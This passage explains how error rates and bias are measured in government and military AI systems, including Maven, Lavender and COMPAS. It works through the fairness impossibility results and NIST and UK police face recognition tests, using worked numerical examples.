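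Retraining helps, but users have very little evidence about the new error rate of a model retrained overnight. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson tells Jon Bateman how American forces supporting Ukraine in 2022 gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. The Economist's review reports that Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Testers often count false detections by area because nobody can count the non-targets in a picture of a forest. At that rate, a search of 400 square kilometres would produce 4,000 false detections. An analyst would also need the number of correct detections to judge how bad that was.

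An enemy who adapts is a bigger problem for a detector than bad weather. If one kind of netting hides a launcher, the enemy can put it on every launcher. The failures are then no longer independent, and a detector that missed 1 percent of targets in tests might miss nearly all of them in the next battle. Withdrawing most of the launchers also lowers the base rate, so precision falls even if the detector works as before.

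Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how accurate and robust its algorithms will be. If she is right, nobody could have predicted the drop from the Afghan figure to the Philippine one, and the only safe course is to test again in each new setting.

### Lavender's 90 percent

The best-known accuracy figure for a military system concerns Israel's Lavender. It comes from an April 2024 article in the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, which cited unnamed intelligence personnel (Fortune, 2024). In a passage reproduced on the website iSideWith, these sources say that colleagues manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system was 90 percent accurate in identifying a person's affiliation with Hamas. They say the army then approved its sweeping use, about two weeks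 into the war.

This figure measures precision, because the checkers looked only at people Lavender had selected. It does not measure how many Hamas members the system missed, and it applies only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample. If commanders later lowered the threshold to get more names, precision probably fell.

The sample of 300 people was large enough that ordinary sampling error would put the true figure between about 86 and 93 percent. A bigger problem is that the checkers counted affiliation with Hamas as correct. Hamas also governed Gaza, and the law of war generally protects a government's civilian employees from attack. It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used and whether they already knew Lavender's rating of each person. If they relied on the same intelligence as the system, they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

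The same errors can look large or small depending on the measure. If the 90 percent figure held for all 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked, about 3,700 of them had no affiliation with Hamas. If the system had assessed all of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people, those errors would give a false positive rate below 0.2 percent.

The error rate of the strikes could differ from Lavender's, depending on what people did with its output, and accounts of that conflict. According to the article's introduction, quoted by Longreads (2024), officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One source said the 20-second check served only to confirm that the target was male. That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to any armed group. If this account is right, human review would have missed most of Lavender's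 errors.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies using AI to identify terrorist operatives. In a reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions. Another IDF statement calls it completely false that such tools select targets autonomously. If analysts followed the directives, the strikes could have had a much lower error rate than Lavender's output. But the directives don't show how often analysts followed them when they had a long list of names to get through.

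Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which sets the two accounts side by side, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy. It also accepts that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems. Until then, the 90 percent figure is an unverified report of an internal check, and there is no reliable public figure for the strikes.

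### Maven and human analysts

In the published comparison for Maven, human analysts outperformed the system. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a newsletter's summary of Bloomberg reporting, states that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. War on the Rocks gives the same two figures and dates them to 2024.

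Neither account specifies whether the 60 percent is recall, precision or overall accuracy. If it is recall, Maven missed four in ten of the objects in the images, and a commander would respond by searching elsewhere for them. If it is precision, four in ten of Maven's labels were wrong, and a commander would check the labels more carefully. The accounts also omit the number of objects in the tests and the time the analysts had for each image.

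The figures also don't show that analysts would do better without Maven. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If analysts can open only 1 percent of the images and find 84 percent of the targets in them, they will find less than 1 percent of all targets, assuming the targets are spread evenly. A detector with a recall of 60 percent that searches every image will find 60 percent of them, though someone then has to deal with its false alarms. More generally, algorithms can exceed people in scale, "but not necessarily in accuracy", according to an introduction to military autonomy from the Modern War Institute at West Point (2026).

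It is not known whether Maven has since caught up with human analysts. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that an early version used in Somalia was wrong in more than half of its detections. The later figure of 60 percent suggests progress, but the tests may have measured different things. CSIS writes that "by all accounts" the system has improved dramatically since 2024, and that it can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement, but gives no error rate for either claim. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon relies on vendors' own benchmarks and cannot independently measure whether the gap with human analysts has narrowed.

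Maven also now includes language models, whose accuracy cannot be judged from a score on recognising vehicles. War on the Rocks cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The benchmark tests general knowledge, not intelligence work, so these figures are not an error rate for Maven. The width of the range is more useful, because it shows that a model's reputation is a poor guide to its performance on a particular task.

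### The target counts from Iran

Officials and journalists have mostly described Maven's performance in the 2026 war against Iran by the number of targets.

| Figure | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 in the first 24 hours | CSIS | Targets that Maven helped to strike |
| About 6,000 in ten days and 7,800 by late March | Manson, who attributes the second figure to Central Command | Targets struck |
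| 13,000 in 38 days | War on the Rocks, citing Pentagon data | Strikes |
| 5,000 in one day | War on the Rocks, citing Project Maven | Claimed speed of targeting |

The last figure, 5,000 a day, probably describes capacity, since 13,000 strikes in 38 days average only about 340 a day. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, likewise reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterward. According to CSIS, the claim of a fivefold gain comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run much of Maven.

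Even for the first day, sources differ on what the figure counts. CSIS counts targets struck, while War on the Rocks describes roughly 1,000 targets that Central Command used Claude and Maven to "generate and prioritize", some of which may never have been attacked. Manson says that the language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in images.

All these figures measure speed or volume. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) also compares volume, reporting that the first day was nearly twice as large as the opening attack on Iraq in 2003. If an analyst mistook a bus for a launcher, striking it would add one to the total of targets struck, just as striking a real launcher would. To judge correctness, an outsider would need to know how many of the objects were what the analysts thought they were, how many civilians the strikes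 harmed, and how many launchers Maven overlooked, none of which the reported counts include.

More strikes cause more harm from errors even if the error rate stays the same. If 2 percent of strikes hit the wrong object, 1,000 strikes produce 20 errors and 5,000 produce 100. The error rate may also rise. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the process now moves so fast that people are quietly losing the ability to verify and cross-check. This is a journalist's judgement based on interviews rather than a measurement, but it fits the experiments in which people accepted more wrong answers when checking took more effort.

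### Measuring people and machine together

Few operators act on a detector's output without any review, so what matters is the error rate of the person and the machine together. That rate can be much lower or much higher than the detector's own. Suppose analysts review the 585 flags from the first example and accept or reject each one. The table compares a careful review with a hurried one, using invented figures.

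| | Detector alone | With careful review | With hurried review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets accepted | 90 | 81 | 88 |
| False alarms accepted | 495 | 45 | 248 |
| Precision | 15% | 64% | 26% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% | 88% |

The detector is the same in all three columns, so testing the software alone could not predict which result a unit would get. The careful analysts remove most of the false alarms but also reject nine real targets. At two minutes per flag, their review would take 19.5 hours of work. The hurried analysts resemble an officer in Manson's book, quoted by Kraus, who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to describe agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession.

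Review can't raise recall above 90 percent, because analysts who look only at flagged objects never see the ten that the detector missed. If Maven's 60 percent figure was its recall, analysts who relied on its detections would find at most 60 percent of the objects in an image, even though they found 84 percent by searching for themselves. The system would then help with images that nobody had time to open, but it would cause analysts to miss more objects in images they would otherwise have searched properly. To find out whether this happens, testers would have to give similar analysts the same images with and without the system.

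In the best-known team result for Maven, Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 and is widely seen as the most efficient in American military history. She presents this as a gain in efficiency and gives no error rate for either cell. Later citations can also misstate such results. Kahn and colleagues cite her brief for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target "accurately", but the hundredfold difference in her comparison is in the number of people.

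Army leaders hope to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that work and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Counting the decisions would not show whether they were still of high quality.

Records from real operations can show some of a system's false alarms but few of its misses. After a strike, analysts assess the damage and may learn whether the object was a launcher, but they learn much less about the objects they rejected or never saw. A welfare office has the same problem if it investigates only the claimants a model flags. To measure both kinds of error, an agency must also check a random sample of the cases the system passed over. A military unit can do something similar in exercises by hiding vehicles in known places.

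In planning, there may be no right answer to compare a system's output with. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, observes that it is easy to measure whether a decision is faster but not whether it is better. He accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle verify its answers. He treats predictions of what an enemy intends differently, because a plan may fail and still have been the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the analysis behind it. He proposes that commanders judge, in every decision cycle, whether staff and software together notice relevant changes, produce plausible explanations and revise them as events unfold.

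This is a sensible description of a good staff, but it is hard to turn into a test. Pfaff's commentary sets no numerical standard for a good fit, so two commanders could watch the same team and disagree about whether it had passed. A vendor whose software identifies vehicles badly could also talk about fit instead of errors. Error rates should come before fit in any assessment where a right answer exists.

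People tend to miss more errors when an aid is consistently accurate, so better software could lead to worse results from the team, a danger Pfaff also raises. Suppose a detector makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and wary analysts catch 80 of them, leaving 20. An improved version makes 50 errors, but the analysts trust it more and catch 20, leaving 30. The detector's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 percent, but the team's error rate has also risen, from 2 to 3 percent. Testers can detect this by mixing cases with known answers, including deliberate errors, into the normal workload after each update and counting how many of the errors analysts catch.

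## How bias is measured and why the measures conflict

To assess bias, evaluators compute a system's error rates and other results separately for each group and compare them. If what the system is meant to detect is more common in one group than in another, making some of the rates equal usually makes others unequal.

### Where bias comes from

In statistics, bias is error that consistently runs in the same direction. Random errors tend to cancel out over many cases, but if a bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy, weighing yourself repeatedly won't remove the error. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) consider this definition too narrow for AI. Their NIST report, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, divides bias into systemic, statistical and human bias.

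Systemic bias comes from how institutions work and doesn't require anyone to be prejudiced. If a welfare office has sent investigators mainly to certain neighbourhoods for years, its files will contain more fraud from those neighbourhoods even if people elsewhere cheat just as often. Statistical bias arises when the data or the calculation misrepresents the population, for example because a developer trained a vehicle detector only on desert images. Human bias comes from mental shortcuts, such as noticing mainly the evidence that fits a first impression. Schwartz and colleagues warn that being made aware of these shortcuts does not give people control over them.

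A fraud model can pick up bias at every stage. If the training data include few recent immigrants, the model can learn little about them. No database records everyone who has committed fraud or a crime, so developers use a stand-in for the outcome they want to predict. Smart Check learned from caseworkers' past conclusions. For COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, researchers generally use new arrests. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so many offenders never appear in such data. If police patrol one area more heavily, its residents will look more criminal in the data than other people who behave the same way.

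Labels reflect the habits of the people who assign them. For example, one caseworker may treat a missing bank statement as suspicious while another treats it as an oversight. Applying the same threshold to everyone can also affect groups differently. If a model has little data on immigrants, their scores will tend to cluster near the average, so a small change in the threshold could flag most of them or almost none. Operators can then add more bias if they overrule flags against applicants who remind them of themselves and accept the rest.

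People also disagree about whether bias is always a fault. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) report that neither states nor experts have agreed on a definition. In a neutral sense, a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London, which may be useful to an owner who drives there. In the other common sense, a biased system treats some group unfairly. The difference affects what people ask for. Someone who cares about reliability wants low error rates, while someone who cares about fairness may want equal error rates across groups. A developer can sometimes make the rates more equal by raising the lower one.

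### Five ways to compare groups

Most comparisons start from four counts for each group: people the system correctly flags (true positives, TP), wrongly flags (false positives, FP), wrongly passes over (false negatives, FN) and correctly passes over (true negatives, TN).

| Measure | Formula for each group | What equality between groups means |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone in the group | The system flags the same share of each group |
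| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | People with nothing to find run the same risk of a flag |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | The system misses the same share of real cases |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | A flag is equally likely to be right |
| Calibration within groups | Share of real cases among people with score s = s | A score means the same thing in each group |

Selection rate is the only one of the five measures that testers can compare across groups without knowing the right answers. American regulators have long used it in employment. Under federal guidelines that Schwartz and colleagues cite, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 50 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants, the ratio is 70 percent, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Courts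 have also looked at whether chance could explain the gap, and they disagree about whether the gap must be large enough to matter in practice. Chouldechova finds equal selection rates hard to justify when a court wants to predict who will reoffend.

A system can be calibrated for two groups without having equal precision for them, and vice versa. Suppose that in both groups a flag is correct 90 percent of the time for people who score 0.9 and 60 percent of the time for people who score 0.6, and that the system flags everyone with either score. If three-quarters of the flagged people in one group scored 0.9, precision for that group is 82.5 percent. If only a quarter of the flagged people in the other group did, precision there is 67.5 percent, even though the scores are calibrated for both groups.

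### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Suppose a benefit office uses a model to find overpayments in two groups of 1,000 claimants. The office has overpaid 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. To treat the groups alike, it requires that, in each group, 80 percent of the model's flags be correct and the model miss 20 percent of overpaid claimants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 500 | 200 |
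| Overpaid and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Overpaid but missed | 100 | 40 |
| Correctly paid claimants | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly paid but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The two requirements determine how many people are wrongly flagged in each group. In group A, the 400 correct flags must be 80 percent of all flags, so another 100 flags are wrong. This means that 100 of the 500 correctly paid people in group A are flagged, or 20 percent. In group B, 40 of the 800 correctly paid people are flagged, or 5 percent. A correctly paid claimant in group A is therefore four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B.

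Chouldechova gives the general relationship. If p is a group's base rate,

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the results differ only because the base rates do.

The office could equalise the false positive rates at the same precision by lowering group A's to 5 percent, but the model would then miss 80 percent of the overpaid claimants in that group. It could not raise group B's rate to 20 percent at the same precision, because 160 wrong flags would require 640 correct ones, and the office overpaid only 200 people in that group. If the office instead equalised selection rates by flagging 350 people in each group, at least 150 of those flagged in group B would have been paid correctly,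 however good the model was.

The remaining option is to let precision differ. With a false positive rate of 10 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent in both groups, precision would be 89 percent in group A and 67 percent in group B. Chouldechova thinks this kind of compromise may be best in some cases, and notes that an agency can reach it by setting a separate threshold for each group. However, an American agency that set thresholds by race would take a legal risk, because courts treat it as discrimination when someone fares worse due to a protected characteristic.

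Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves, without any threshold. They require calibration within each group. They also require that real cases have the same average score in both groups, and that everyone else does too. A short calculation shows why these conditions clash. Let y be the average score of the real cases and x the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group must equal its base rate:

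p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation holds for both only when y is 1 and x is 0. The system must then give every real case a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

All three conditions can therefore be met only when prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can be approximately met only when one of those is close to true. When base rates are equal, giving everybody the same score meets all three conditions, but such scores are useless. If an agency looks only at flags and not at scores, a system that never flags anyone wrongly also avoids the conflict, because its false positive rate is zero in every group, even if it misses many real cases.

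Removing group membership from the model's inputs doesn't avoid the problem, because the theorem already assumes that scores are assigned without that information. Replacing the model with caseworkers doesn't help either, because the theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Both papers responded to an argument that began in 2016, when ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014, matched them with later criminal records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated a score above 4 as a prediction that the person would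 reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, reanalysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias, as reported in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its defence relied on precision, which was similar for both races and slightly higher for Black defendants. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also well calibrated by race.

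Both calculations were right. Higher-risk scores were correct about equally often for each race, which is what matters to a judge who sees one. But a defendant who will never be arrested again cares about his chance of getting a higher-risk score anyway, and that chance differed greatly by race.

Base rates explain most of that difference. If COMPAS's precision and miss rate had matched their overall values for both races, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would have required COMPAS to miss about 70 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

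That the gap was largely unavoidable doesn't make it harmless. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high score leads to a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the races is

(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a high score added 30 days in jail, Black defendants who did not reoffend would spend an average of 6.4 more days there than white defendants who did not reoffend. If a high score led to a place on a job scheme, Black defendants would get more help at the same error rates. Officials therefore can't choose a fairness measure sensibly until they know what will happen to the people a system flags.

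The data are also open to question. ProPublica checked 400 cases and found that it had matched almost 4 percent of them with the wrong records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports a more important error in the two-year samples. Both problems are reasons not to rely on the exact percentages, but neither affects Chouldechova's formula, which holds for any set of counts. More fundamentally, a base rate of 51 percent describes arrests, not crimes, so part of the difference in base rates may come from policing.

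A tool that passes a test for race can fail the same test for sex. ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of men and 47.5 percent of women rated high risk reoffended within two years. A judge who read the label the same way for both would be too severe with women. Northpointe offered a separate risk test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### What the records leave out

An agency can compare groups only if it knows who belongs to them. Amsterdam could do this for Smart Check because it knew applicants' gender and nationality. An agency that doesn't record such facts, perhaps to protect privacy, can try to infer them, but mistakes make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose that two equally large groups of correctly paid claimants have false positive rates of 20 and 5 percent, and that the agency assigns one person in five to the wrong group. It will measure rates of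 17 and 8 percent, so the first group's rate will appear to be about twice the second's when it is actually four times as high. Visible traits are not a reliable substitute. Schwartz and colleagues cite research that found skin type to be a poor stand-in for race because it varies widely within racial groups and overlaps between them.

Estimates for small groups are uncertain. If a model wrongly flags none of 20 correctly paid claimants from a small minority, its actual false positive rate for that minority could still be as high as 14 percent. In ProPublica's analysis, with other factors held constant, Native American defendants' odds of a higher score could have been anywhere from slightly below those of white defendants to about 18 times as high.

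Checking each characteristic separately can also miss bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 percent of Dutch women and of foreign men, but 15 percent of Dutch men and of foreign women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 10 percent for women, men, Dutch people and foreigners, so separate checks by sex and nationality would show no difference. Checking every combination would reveal the problem, but five yes-or-no characteristics already make 32 groups, and the groups soon become too small to test. Disability is even harder to test this way, since a hiring test may shut out one applicant because of her particular impairment even when disabled applicants as a group do as well as everyone else.

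The most serious gap is that agencies often learn the truth only about people they acted on, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose an office investigates 200 flagged claimants in each of two groups and finds that it overpaid 160 in each group. Precision is 80 percent for both, but the office can't calculate the other error rates because it never investigated anyone else. It may have missed 40 overpaid claimants in one group and 400 in the other. Precision is therefore the easiest measure for an agency to report, but as the example with two groups of 1,000 showed, it can be equal even when innocent people in one group are four times as likely to be flagged. If the office retrains the model on the same investigations, the training data will still include no one the old model failed to flag.

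Even the outcomes an agency records can mislead if some groups are more likely to be caught. Suppose that half of each group reoffends and that a perfect system flags exactly those people. Police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in a heavily patrolled group and 60 percent in another. Measured against arrests, the system appears to have a precision of 80 percent for the first group and 60 percent for the second, and false positive rates of 17 and 29 percent. The perfect system therefore looks biased against the less patrolled group. A developer who tried to correct this by flagging fewer people in that group would create a real bias against the heavily patrolled one.

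Chouldechova acknowledges that unequal detection could make her own comparisons misleading. For benefit claims, random checks of unflagged people can supply some of the missing data if they cover every group and investigators apply the same standard to everyone. Courts can't run such checks as easily, because a judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released.

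### Civilians who resemble combatants

Targeting systems have all of these problems, and it is also less clear which groups to compare. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which draws on a workshop with 15 experts, describes two ways bias can harm civilians. A system may mistake them for targets, or it may fail to detect them. The first error is a false positive in a system that looks for fighters, and the second is a false negative in a system that estimates how many civilians are near a target.

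Race, sex and age matter in war too, but the people most at risk may belong to a group that no census records. If enemy fighters wear no uniforms, developers have to rely on indirect signs to identify them. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of prepaid phone cards, which a system might treat as a sign of enemy status even though many migrant workers use them. A group of men with rifles may also be mistaken for fighters when they are hunting or celebrating.

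Suppose that 9,900 civilian men live in a district and 900 of them are migrant workers. A system that relied only on prepaid phones might wrongly flag 810 of the migrant workers and 450 of the other men. Its false positive rate would be about 13 percent overall, but 90 percent for migrant workers and 5 percent for everyone else. A real system would probably combine several signs, which might narrow or widen the gap. Testers who sorted the results by age or religion could easily miss the pattern. They would think to check migrant workers only if they knew the district well or knew that the system relied on phones. A faithful explanation could show them that it did.

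The system may fail to detect other civilians at all. A detector trained on images without wheelchairs may miss people who use them, and a system that infers civilian presence from phone activity may miss people without phones. Data from before a war can make this worse because, according to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict.

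Equal error rates are not enough here. A developer could equalize the rates in the phone example by wrongly marking 90 percent of all civilian men. The law of war prohibits directing attacks at civilians of any group, so how many civilians a system misidentifies matters more than whether its errors are spread evenly across groups. Comparing groups is still useful because it shows where the errors are concentrated. SIPRI notes that lawyers disagree about whether the law's ban on discriminatory treatment applies to targeting at all, but it argues that negligently failing to prevent a foreseeable bias could breach the separate duty to take precautions.

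The measures also still conflict. Suppose that fighters make up 10 percent of the men in one town and 1 percent in another, and that the system has a precision of 90 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent in both. By Chouldechova's formula, a civilian man in the first town, where more fighters live, is about 11 times as likely as one in the second to be wrongly marked as a fighter. A commander who checked only precision would miss this difference, because precision is the same in both towns.

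Testers can calculate such rates for a real system only if they know who was actually a fighter, and armed forces often never establish this. After a strike, the attacker may have no access to the site and no evidence beyond the intelligence that led to the strike. The answer can also depend on legal judgement. In a conflict with an armed group, combatant status does not formally exist, and whether someone is a lawful target depends mainly on his conduct or his function in the group. Two lawyers who had all the facts could still disagree about whether a man who sometimes drives for the group is a lawful target.

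If analysts use the same assumption to choose targets and to check the results, they can miss a bias entirely. Blanchard and Bruun cite research on human targeting decisions that treated men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets. If analysts classify the dead by the same rule, every such man killed counts as a correct hit, and measured precision for this group is 100 percent however many were civilians.

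Testers can avoid this circularity before deployment by using cases with known answers. They could film hunters, wedding guests, wheelchair users and people surrendering in locally customary ways, and count how often a detector misclassifies people in each group. SIPRI suggests testing for discriminatory outputs during states' legal reviews of new weapons. It also warns that collecting representative data on a local population may mean more surveillance of that population.

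Staged footage works well for testing systems that recognise people and objects in images. It is much less useful for systems that infer a person's status from months of calls, contacts and movements, which testers can't realistically stage. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured limiting where machines make such judgements, by keeping autonomous weapons that use AI out of populated areas and using them only against objects that are military by nature, such as weapons depots. For decision-support systems, SIPRI recommends that operators check each output against other sources. This can catch a biased recommendation, but only if the other sources don't rest on the same assumption about who the enemy is.

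## Bias assessments of government and military systems

Most published bias assessments concern face recognition, because testers know who is in each photograph and can count the errors for every group. Welfare agencies have released a few bias assessments, and armed forces have released almost none.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Face recognition software turns a photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two such lists are. If the similarity score reaches a set threshold, the software reports a match. Border gates compare a traveller with one passport photograph, while the police usually search a whole database for an unknown face.

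Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers for NIST on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, taken from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. The rate at which an algorithm missed a true match usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 and sometimes by more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had higher false positive rates than men, and children and the elderly had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

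The algorithms also differed greatly. Several from Chinese developers had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, and a few very accurate search algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups. A police force therefore could not learn from the test whether its own software was biased, unless that software was among the 189 tested. Grother and colleagues advised owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images.

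They also criticised the many academic studies that set the same false positive rate for every group before comparing how often an algorithm misses people in each. This hides the problem because it in effect gives each group its own threshold. Real systems nearly always apply one threshold to everyone, so false positive rates can differ between groups.

NIST now regularly publishes *FRTE Demographics*, which sets each face recognition algorithm's threshold so that, overall, 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a false match. It then measures the false match rate separately by region of birth, age and sex. The two people in each comparison share all three characteristics, which makes the test harder because strangers of the same age, sex and origin look more alike.

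*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from June, shows that the differences persist. It charts false matches between men aged 20 to 35 for one algorithm, which wrongly matched two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Neither rate would matter much at a border gate that makes one comparison per traveller. In a search of millions of faces, both would produce many false matches, and the higher rate would produce about 15 times as many as the lower.

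### The British police database

British police can use facial recognition software to search about 19 million custody photographs. Until late 2025, the public knew little about how the software performed on different groups of people. The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned a test of the software, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

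The testers photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. They mixed one picture of each volunteer into a set of about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. They then searched this set with other pictures of the volunteers, including selfies and smartphone photographs. The right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

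A different set of 3,914 searches was for people whose photographs were not in the database, so any result was a false positive. The table shows the share of these searches that returned at least one wrong person, for the two groups of women that differed most. The second column shows the share of searches that found a person who was in the database.

| Threshold | Correct person found, all groups | False positives, Black women | False positives, white women | Gap in percentage points |
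|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.2 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 9.8 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 3.2% | 35.3 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 14.9% | 56.7 |

The size of the disparity depends on both the threshold and the measure used. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduces Black women's rate from about 100 times white women's to about five times, but widens the gap between the two rates from 10 percentage points to 57. Someone who reported only the ratio would conclude that the lower threshold had made the software fairer.

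The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise. If the searches were spread evenly over the volunteers, the 82 white women account for about 800 searches, so a rate of 0.1 percent means roughly one false positive. One more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly. The rate for the 60 Black women is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 percent, but it is clearly higher than the rate for the white women.

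At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5 percent for Black people overall, but 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. Averages by ethnicity alone would have concealed much of this difference.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated the false positives, but the software then found 99 percent of the Asian men who were in the database and only 83 percent of the Black men. A missed match may benefit a guilty person, but it does not help crime victims or the families of missing people whom the police are trying to identify.

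A false positive harms someone in the database, usually of the same group as the person in the search photograph, whom the software puts forward as a possible suspect. The unknown person in the search photograph loses nothing directly. The laboratory estimated the effect at a threshold of 0.70, assuming the search photographs had the same mix of people as recent arrests. In that estimate, Black women made up about 1 percent of the arrests but 9 percent of the top-ranked wrong candidates. The real database does not hold equal numbers from each group, so the actual share would differ.

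### What the Home Office and the police did next

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) described the problem as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". It did not give the threshold that police use, but stated that at this threshold the software finds more than 99 percent of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the false positive rates differed widely. If police use a threshold in that range, the circumstances are not as limited as the *Summary* suggests.

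The police had known about the bias for more than a year. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the laboratory's findings reached police chiefs in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the order the following month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56 to 14 percent.

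The fairer setting removed many matches, but nobody has published how many of them were correct. In the laboratory's test, even raising the setting all the way from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8 percent of the correct matches. A fall of three-quarters therefore suggests that many of the lost results were false, or that police images are much worse than the test images. Either explanation would be a reason for caution about the lower setting. A sample of old searches in which investigators later established the person's identity could have shown how many of the lost matches were correct.

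The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, learned of the bias only in the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). It called it disappointing that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

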